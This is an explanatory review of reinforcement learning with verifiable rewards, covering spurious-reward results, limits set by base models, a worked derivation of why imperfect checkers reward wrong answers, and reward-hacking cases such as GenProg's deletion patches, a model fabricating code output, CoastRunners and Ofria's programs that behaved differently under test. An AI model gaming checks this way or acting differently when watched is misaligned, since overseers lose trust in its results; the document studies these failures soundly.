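In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised the score, and they put the gains from their various broken rewards at 15 to 20 points or more. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they improved the same model's score by 19.4% without any training,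 by replacing Qwen's default prompt with one unrelated to the problem. Much of the apparent learning on this benchmark may therefore be a change in how the model responds to a question. The researchers also found that the benefit did not carry over to other model families.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to the limits GRPO puts on each update, which is one of several explanations researchers have offered. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, further rewards stop affecting it but penalties still lower it, and the reverse happens past the lower limit. A token with a 90% probability can never rise by the 20% needed to pass the upper limit. It can only pass the lower one, where rewards still raise it but penalties have no effect. Random rewards would then make the model's most likely habits even more likely. In Qwen's mathematics models, one such habit is to work through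 a problem in Python code without running it, which often leads to the right answer.

Others suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers, and describes a circuit in the model involved in retrieving them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination from similar problems in the training and validation sets of MATH.

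In that last paper, Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation. They found that the cap makes a model more confident under random rewards, but that greater confidence alone does not improve its answers. They propose that random rewards do more damage when a model gives more wrong answers that can be rewarded. A strong model gives few, so it loses little and is more likely to improve overall. They think this improvement can happen without contamination.

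Mao and colleagues tested these accounts on OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. They generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorised answers. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Random rewards produced large gains in some runs only after the model entered mid-training, the stage after pretraining when the data changes from mostly web text to a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text.

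They then trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain any difference between them. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

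The best individual runs showed much larger gains, and one raised the later checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%. But choosing the best of 16 runs by accuracy reintroduces up to four bits of information about correctness, which the random rewards were meant to exclude. The averages are a fairer measure of the effect of random rewards, and they still differ clearly between the checkpoints.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so that the model had no problems to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. This is hard to explain unless the model already had the ability and needed only to start using it consistently. The new problems rule out simple recall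 of test answers, although the task-focused text in mid-training may well have included many problems of the same kind.

### Limits set by the base model

Training on random rewards can bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, but correct rewards may do more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether they do by giving base models many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

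Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average on a single try is 5.5%. With 256 tries, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the model becomes far more reliable on a single try, averaging 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

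Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when given one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models gave. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

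A base model given enough tries could guess some numerical answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

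The result is less secure as a general limit, because it comes from fairly small open models and the training methods of early 2025. Yue and colleagues expected that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. A curriculum could plausibly help because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, but easier problems may teach it steps that later make a first success possible.

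Other results still point to the importance of pretraining. In Absolute Zero, the same method added 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. Some mistakes may also come from pretraining. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that before any reinforcement learning on weak tests, small models already wrote the wrong programs that those tests accept. DeepSeek similarly explains its own success by saying that pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

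R1-Zero's most famous output fits this description. Partway through an algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began to check its work. Its post-training included no demonstrations of this, and the reward did not score it. But people write like this when they notice their own errors, and the base model had learned from a great deal of human writing. Reinforcement learning probably made this human habit more frequent because it led to correct answers.

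The evidence so far therefore favours the view that much of RLVR's effect, at least in smaller models and shorter runs, is to select among abilities from pretraining. It is still unclear how much more a model gains from longer or better-designed training. This uncertainty has limited importance for the proposal to train AI without human models. If RLVR mostly selects, the model reasons with methods it learned from people. If RLVR also creates new methods, it adds them to what the model already knew about people, because a reward for correct answers creates no particular pressure to erase that knowledge.

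### RLVR and the original conditions

The table below applies the proposal's six conditions to RLVR in its usual form. Absolute Zero would do better on the second condition, and R1-Zero meets the third throughout its post-training.

| Condition | Does ordinary RLVR meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data contain little information about people | No | The base model learns from web pages and books. |
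| 2. Tasks have precise goals and reveal little about people | Partly | Mathematics and contest problems have precise goals, but people write most of them, and fixing a reported bug means working out what somebody wanted. |
| 3. Feedback comes from neither people nor a model of their judgement, and scores results | Yes, during RLVR itself | A program scores the final answer. Most developers also use preference training, which breaks the condition for the model as a whole. |
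| 4. Developers can confirm that the model is not thinking about people | No | Ordinary training includes no such inspection, and the base model would fail it. |
| 5. Auditors keep their judgements out of training, and developers do not revise the system until it passes | Partly | The checker does not reward a reviewer's approval, but developers read the outputs and change the training, as DeepSeek did after R1-Zero. |
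| 6. The system stays within its domain and could not quickly learn about people | No | Developers release most of these models as general assistants, and the models already know about people. |

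## How can a checker end up rewarding wrong answers?

A model can hack its reward without knowing anything about people. It only has to occasionally produce an answer that the checker accepts but nobody wanted. Neither the training objective nor its best solution contains any term for what people believe or approve of.

### Intended and measured reward

The intended reward for a model's answer *y* is 1 if the answer does what the task's designers wanted and 0 if it does not. The measured reward, *r*(*y*), is the number the checker returns. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, so its measured reward is 1 but its intended reward is 0. A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects.

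In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise one reward as a stand-in for another. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A language model is a policy that chooses its answers partly at random. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. The pair of rewards, measured and true, is therefore hackable. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows the same plan every day, a higher-scoring plan is never worth less than a lower-scoring one. But it can be if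 the robot is able to vary its plan at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day earns a measured reward of 1 and is worth 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on a random 60% of days, and nothing on the others, earns a higher measured reward of 1.2 but is worth only 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When policies can be stochastic, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Any partial checker that accepts some answers and rejects others is therefore hackable.

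They also caution that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The danger comes from wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model can find. A checker whose only fault is rejecting some right answers counts as hackable, but a model can earn its reward only by answering correctly.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on 2% of inputs. A test on a random input misses the fault 98% of the time, so the program passes *n* independent tests with probability

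$$(1 - 0.02)^n$$

A program that fails on 2% of inputs passes three random tests 94% of the time and 105 tests 12% of the time. Both sizes are realistic, since MBPP, a standard set of basic Python problems, averages 3.1 tests per problem, and the extended version Zhang compared it with averages 105.4. Getting the chance of a pass below 1% would take 228 tests. A program that fails on only one input in a thousand would still pass 105 tests 90% of the time.

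Good test writers pick awkward inputs on purpose instead of drawing them at random, which catches more faults than this calculation suggests. But developers usually settle on a set of tests before training and don't change it, so a given wrong program passes either every time or never. A fixed set also lets a program fit the tests themselves, as the Fibonacci lookup table does.

### The best solution to the training objective

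The version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has an exact solution. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to some question, and π(*y*) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

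$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(*y*) equals log π₀(*y*) plus *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating on evidence: the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

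With a reward of 0 or 1, training multiplies the relative probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), whether the answer is honest or false. So if honest passes start out four times as common as false ones, they stay four times as common.

If the starting model answers a question honestly 2% of the time and with a false positive 0.5% of the time, and β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,026. The honest answers get a weight of 0.02 × 22,026 = 440.5, the false positives get 0.005 × 22,026 = 110.1, and the failures stay at 0.975. Dividing each weight by the total of 551.6 gives 79.9% honest answers, 20.0% false positives and 0.2% failures. The measured success rate is now nearly 100%, although one answer in five is wrong.

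The table keeps false positives at 0.5% of answers before training and varies only how often the model passes with a correct answer. If it never does, false positives have a weight of 110.1 after training, against 0.995 for everything else, and make up 99.1% of its answers.

| Honest passes before | Honest passes after | False positives after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
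| 2% | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 16.5% | 82.7% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% |

A checker that accepts some wrong answers creates an incentive to hack, but how likely a model is to try a hack depends on its earlier training. Most language models start by training on human text, which includes buggy programs, hard-coded values and plausible guesses as well as good solutions. Human text therefore affects reward hacking even when the hack has nothing to do with people. Training without it would change how likely the model is to try a hack, but the incentive would remain as long as the checker accepted wrong answers.

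Harder tasks make hacking more likely, because genuine solutions become rarer while a shortcut such as a lookup table may stay just as easy. Zhang saw something like this when training three small models. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing answer, every passing answer failed the extended tests, although some of those failures were later found to be the fault of the extended tests.

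*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula holds for human feedback training. The false positives are different, however. With unit tests, a false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests. With a reward model, it is an answer that people would wrongly approve of, so training favours whatever misleads people. This difference matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument.

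*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows that simple programs can exploit a faulty checker without access to its code or any ability to model a person. One program kept the answer templates that scored well and altered them at random. Another kept a single adjustable number for each template. The template search reached an average reward of 0.967 from a faulty mathematics checker that accepted a correct number in the wrong place, but a stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers. Simply trying templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, because the pool contained many templates that worked as exploits. The experiment therefore shows that reward can amplify a hack, but not that these programs could invent one.

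### Where real training departs from the formula

Many developers omit the drift penalty. Without it, any mixture of passing answers earns the maximum reward, so the mixture a model ends up with depends on the path training takes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed that path for GRPO by sorting a model's answers into a few recurring methods. They found that training resembles natural selection, in that among methods that are always right, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the rest.

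GRPO gives a reliable false positive the same reward as an honest answer, so their result should apply to both. If all the honest passes in the 2% example use one method, that method should replace the false positives entirely. But if the honest passes are split evenly among ten methods, each starts at 0.2%. A lookup table at 0.5% is then the most common method, and it should replace the honest ones even though honest passes are four times as common overall.

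A penalty may not fully prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximising average reward, and a penalty opposes that pressure without removing it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran toy simulations with a penalty, starting from eight random models, and all eight ended up passing almost every time with very little variety in their answers.

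Training also usually stops well short of the optimum. A false positive that the model produces with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 4% of groups of eight answers. If the model has no other way to pass, the other 96% of groups provide no training signal. Stopping early can have much the same effect as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

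Exploration sets another limit, because an answer that the model never samples might as well have a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by 22,026 still gives zero. A hack that turns up once in a million attempts will probably never earn a reward on a question that the model tries 16 times. This protects against elaborate exploits more than simple ones, although a model could reach an elaborate exploit through simpler steps that each earn some reward.

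The formula also treats each question separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. A shortcut that is rewarded on impossible problems might spread to easy ones. Skills learned on easy problems might also make the impossible ones solvable, which would raise the odds of success without the shortcut. Experiments are therefore needed to show how closely trained models keep to their starting odds.

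### Random and persistent errors

A checker's error leads to hacking only if the model can learn to trigger it. Suppose a checker accepts each wrong answer with probability 20% and rejects each right answer with probability 10%, independently each time. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong answer 0.2, whatever the answer contains. The model can increase its average reward only by being right more often.

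In the earlier example, with 2% right answers and β at 0.1, this unreliable checker would raise the share of right answers to 95.7%. The persistent checker accepted only about 0.5% of the wrong answers, but always the same ones, and training against it had an optimum with 79.9% right answers. So a checker that accepts wrong answers about 40 times as often leads to a better result, provided its errors are random.

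Rad and colleagues summarise random errors with a single number:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

For the unreliable checker, *J* is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Without a drift penalty, their analysis predicts that training eventually reaches the same accuracy for any positive *J*, but more slowly when *J* is small. The model learns nothing when *J* is zero and gets worse when *J* is negative. With a penalty, the checker's errors also lower the final accuracy, so the model trained with the unreliable checker in the example stops at 95.7% instead of the 99.8% it would reach with perfect verdicts.

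To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Afterwards it solved 20.8% with accurate verdicts, 18.6% with *J* at 0.7, 13.4% with *J* at 0 and 0.16% with *J* at −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether training with noisy verdicts would eventually catch up. At the same *J*, false positives did more harm than false negatives.

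Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. They inverted the test results for whole groups of answers, choosing the groups afresh each time a problem came up. Average scores stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and fell by 2 points at 30%, though their margins of error allow for larger losses. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. At 20%, the average advantage keeps the correct sign and is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal size. Their title is too broad as general advice because, as they acknowledge, these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, which are the kind of error weak unit tests have.

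In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added persistent errors to an exact checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Persistent false negatives, where the checker rejects correct answers, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

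Persistent false positives did lasting damage. In results collected by Gupta and Joshi, normal training reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the trigger word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could say "Certainly" and still solve the problem correctly, but to earn the "python" reward, it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger causes collapse when it is common at the start of training and the answers containing it tend to be wrong. Rare triggers that come with wrong answers usually die out.

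The formula explains why a trigger's starting frequency matters, but not the collapse. If a checker accepts every right answer, right answers are at least as common at the optimum as they were at the start, which was roughly 20% for these models. Competition between methods, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis, could push accuracy lower. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a run as reward hacking only when true performance falls below the starting model's. By that definition, the "python" run is hacking, but the worked example is not, despite its false positives, because its right answers rose from 2% to 79.9%.

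A checker that makes fewer errors can still do more harm to training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or consistently guessing too low.

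Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. One checker rewarded explanations that cited enough reasons and ignored unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the measured score reached 0.940. Another checker used an outdated policy with a rule missing, but the model trained on it did about as well as with exact rewards, scoring 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. Under GRPO, an error that leaves the ranking of answers mostly intact does little harm. Random errors could also do harm. When a checker misread each possible reason 15% of the time, the true score fell to 0.678, partly because a single explanation gave the checker many chances to err.

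Researchers still lack a full theory of persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi note that Rad and colleagues analyzed random errors, but that no equivalent analysis exists for errors a model can learn to trigger under GRPO. The formula for the optimum shows why such errors are dangerous, but to predict how much damage they will do, researchers also need to know how the model's methods compete during training.

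## Do systems trained with no human data exploit their checkers too?

Systems trained with no human data also exploit their checkers when those checkers are incomplete. Long before language models could write code, evolved programs and game-playing agents that had never read human text were exploiting tests, simulators and scoring rules. Systems that learned from an exact or nearly exact checker have done this much less. Some of them, such as AlphaZero, are among the best-known achievements in AI, but each works in a narrow domain, and it is unclear whether the same approach can produce anything more general.

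### Games, algebra and formal proofs

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good example of a powerful system that contains no knowledge about people. As Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, it learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go "from nothing but the rules". It starts with a random neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and pick better moves than the network would pick alone. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its estimate matches the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

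The rules determine who has won, and the designers wanted the system to win, so the checker can give a false positive only if the code for the rules has a bug. DeepMind reported no exploits.

Whether a checker is exact depends on the goal. People usually finish a game of Go by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them, but many computer programs count every stone left on the board as alive. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero-style programs to beat KataGo, a very strong program that had itself learned through self-play. One of these adversaries left a few hopeless stones in areas that KataGo had effectively won. When KataGo passed and the game ended, those areas did not count as KataGo's under the computer rule because the hopeless stones were still there. The adversary won nearly every game against KataGo playing without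 search. These were real wins by the researchers' standard, since the goal they had set was to win under the computer rule, but a human player would have scored them as losses.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search into a game for one player. A three-dimensional array *T* represents the multiplication task. On each move the program picks three vectors and subtracts their product from the array, and it wins when only zeros remain. A winning game of *R* moves therefore gives

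$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Each term corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. Every move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter algorithms score higher. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from artificial examples. Finding the vectors for a given array is very hard, but a program can easily make an array with a known solution by choosing random vectors and adding up their products.

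AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Simple arithmetic confirms the result, and the researchers reported no exploits. But the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, which treats every even number as zero, and DeepMind stated this restriction. If someone had wanted a method for ordinary numbers, checking it modulo 2 would have been only a partial check, because an algorithm whose output is wrong by 2 would pass.

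AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, contains a language model that was not trained on human language. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, had a program draw random diagrams and a deduction engine work out everything that followed from them. They then traced which premises each conclusion needed. This gave them about 100 million theorems with proofs, on which they trained the model from scratch. About 9 million of the proofs relied on points that the theorem did not mention. From these, the model learned to add helpful points to a diagram, which is often the hardest part of an olympiad problem. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program, by having the model suggest points until the engine could complete a proof.

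The researchers reported no exploits by AlphaGeometry either, but it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero because its language model learned by predicting text, with no reward to maximise. People also supplied much of the mathematics by writing the engine's rules of deduction and the list of constructions the program used to build its diagrams.

In *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) introduced Minimo, a small, randomly initialised language model given only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. The model proposes a conjecture, under constraints that guarantee it is well formed, and then searches for a proof. A proof checker verifies each step. The model trains on its successful proofs and also learns to propose conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty. Absolute Zero works similarly but starts from a base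 model pretrained on human text. Minimo got better at proving theorems taken from human sources, which it had not trained on.

Poesia and colleagues reported no false proofs from Minimo, which has an exact proof checker. If the goal is interesting mathematics, its score for conjectures is only a partial check on which theorems it chooses. A conjecture counts as hard when the current model was unlikely to produce the proof, and a long, pointless statement can be hard in that sense.

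AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero, but its network was first trained on human material. According to Physics World, it treats formal mathematics as a game, earns its reward for correct proofs, and reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The reinforcement learning used about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly one million problems written by people.

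Mathematical text and code presumably contain less about people than the whole web does, though they still include explanations, comments and mistakes. AlphaProof therefore meets the proposal's third condition, on feedback, much better than the first, on training data. A proof of a mistranslated statement can be wrongly counted as solving the original problem, but this matters little in training, where any valid proof is useful practice. For the olympiad itself, people translated the problems by hand.

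### GenProg's patches

Automated program repair offers the best measurements of what happens with a partial checker. GenProg, which Claire Le Goues, Westley Weimer and others developed from 2009, starts with a program that fails at least one of a set of tests. It makes many variants by deleting statements or by copying and swapping statements from elsewhere in the same program. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to survive and be combined with others. The search stops when a variant passes every test. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 real bugs, at a computing cost of about $8 each.

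GenProg has no neural network and no model of what a reviewer might accept. The only human-written material it uses is the program it is repairing.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, along with those of two related systems. RSRepair replaces the evolutionary search with a random one, and AE tries single edits in a systematic order. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality.

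| System | Bugs with a reported patch | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty scripts for running the tests. Some checked only that a program had exited normally and ignored its output. The drop from 18 to 2 came from the tests themselves. GenProg had produced 110 patches that really passed, often several for one bug, but 104 of them only removed functionality.

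Suppose a program crashes when a user chooses a certain option. If the tests check that the crash is gone but not that the option works, a patch that deletes the option's code will pass them all. Some of the real patches removed features people wanted, and some introduced security holes.

Kali, which can only delete code, did as well as the three more elaborate systems, which suggests that exploiting a checker takes little ingenuity. Qi and colleagues then wrote extra tests that ruled out the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those bugs, but it found no patches that passed. The correct fixes were apparently outside the edits it could make, or too rare to find. The optimum calculated for language models looks much the same when honest solutions start at 0%.

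### Digital evolution and game-playing agents

Other cases come from digital evolution, in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and a score determines which survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved. He wanted them to walk or crawl, but some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly for as long as the test lasted. In a five-in-a-row contest on an unlimited board, one evolved player won by choosing squares very far away. Opposing programs ran out of memory trying to expand their representation of the board to include the move, and they crashed, which counted as a loss. GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which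 counted as sorted because it had nothing out of order.

The case most relevant to AI safety comes from Charles Ofria's work on small programs that copied themselves and competed for computing time. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to climb again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those of the main environment. The programs evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed the test.

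These programs could not have had a model of what Ofria was looking for. Mutations survived only if they happened to look slow during the test. This is the in-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, but with an automatic test in place of a human judge. It qualifies their argument, because selection can find the weak points of a fixed test without any knowledge of its designer. Keeping human models out therefore protects an audit only if the audit stays out of the training process.

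Agents that learn video games from the screen and the score behave similarly. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent collected points by spinning in circles while its boat was on fire. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI, which ran the experiment in 2016, had assumed a high score would require finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

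In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play Atari games by random variation and selection. One agent finished the first level of Q*bert and then began hopping around, seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the agent collected close to a million points. It had found a bug that the researchers had not known about.

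We can't tell from stories like these how often exploits occur, because researchers remember and publish the surprising ones. The study of GenProg is better evidence because Qi and colleagues examined every reported patch from a fixed set of 105 bugs. The contrast with AlphaZero is also imperfect, because board games differ from software repair in many ways besides the quality of the checker, and researchers seldom report exploits they looked for and did not find. A cleaner experiment would be to add a known flaw to the proof checker of a system like Minimo and measure how long the system takes to find it.

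Even so, the older cases confirm that a system can hack its reward without knowing about people or having the bad habits that language models pick up from human code. Tricks like deleting a statement or falling over are simple enough for a system to find by chance.

### Abstract data before text

AlphaZero plays three board games, and AlphaGeometry proves theorems about points and lines. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for systems that could do science or engineering in general, which would need much broader abilities. Those abilities might come partly from abstract data that a simple program generates, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists or the successive states of a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule). This data contains almost nothing about people. Several groups have used it for "pre-pretraining", a short stage before a model learns from ordinary text.

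Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that training a model first on abstract sequences teaches it skills it can use elsewhere. In one test, a small model saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall which symbol was paired with another. Training first on balanced brackets raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the abstract sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their structure, the best results across their tests fell to the level of a model with no such training.

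They then tried larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text, computer code and mathematics questions. Including abstract data as just 0.1% to 0.3% of the training tokens improved the results. A model trained on this data first could match ordinary pretraining with 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics. These savings are useful, but text still made up nearly all of the training data, and 55% of a huge web corpus still contains a great deal about people.

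Two later studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. In nine of the 12 combinations of model size and text mixture they compared in detail, training first on a language of interleaved brackets raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points. The mean gain among those nine was 1.6 points. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the bracket stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text did little, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

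In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, however, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same amount of computation, so training on abstract data left less for training on text. Under that rule, abstract data never improved the prediction of text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a person might learn from. Training on the same text several times worked better than any of the abstract data they tried.

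Stern and colleagues found that adding the abstract stage as extra computation helped models trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. They also reproduced an earlier 5.4% gain from cellular automata, then changed the network's random starting values. The change improved models trained with and without abstract data, but it helped those without it more, which closed the gap. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from poor starting values. Models also gradually forgot what they had learned from the abstract data once they moved on to text.

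Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicts text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues relied on benchmark scores and did not vary the starting values. Abstract data may well have some benefit at large scale, but both studies show it only as an aid to learning from text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a 13-fold increase in mathematical data did not change the gain, but that the gain collapsed when they removed web text from the later training.

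These experiments score models on predicting human text or answering questions written in human language. A model that had never seen a language would fail both even if it could reason, so the experiments don't directly test whether a model could learn to reason from abstract data alone. They do suggest that replacing the web with an easily produced artificial curriculum does not work yet.

### Ineffable Intelligence

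David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, thinks a more ambitious version will work. He left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first investment round in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver argues language models only recombine what people have already written. He wants agents to act in simulated worlds and discover things nobody has written down. The company had no product as of September 2026.

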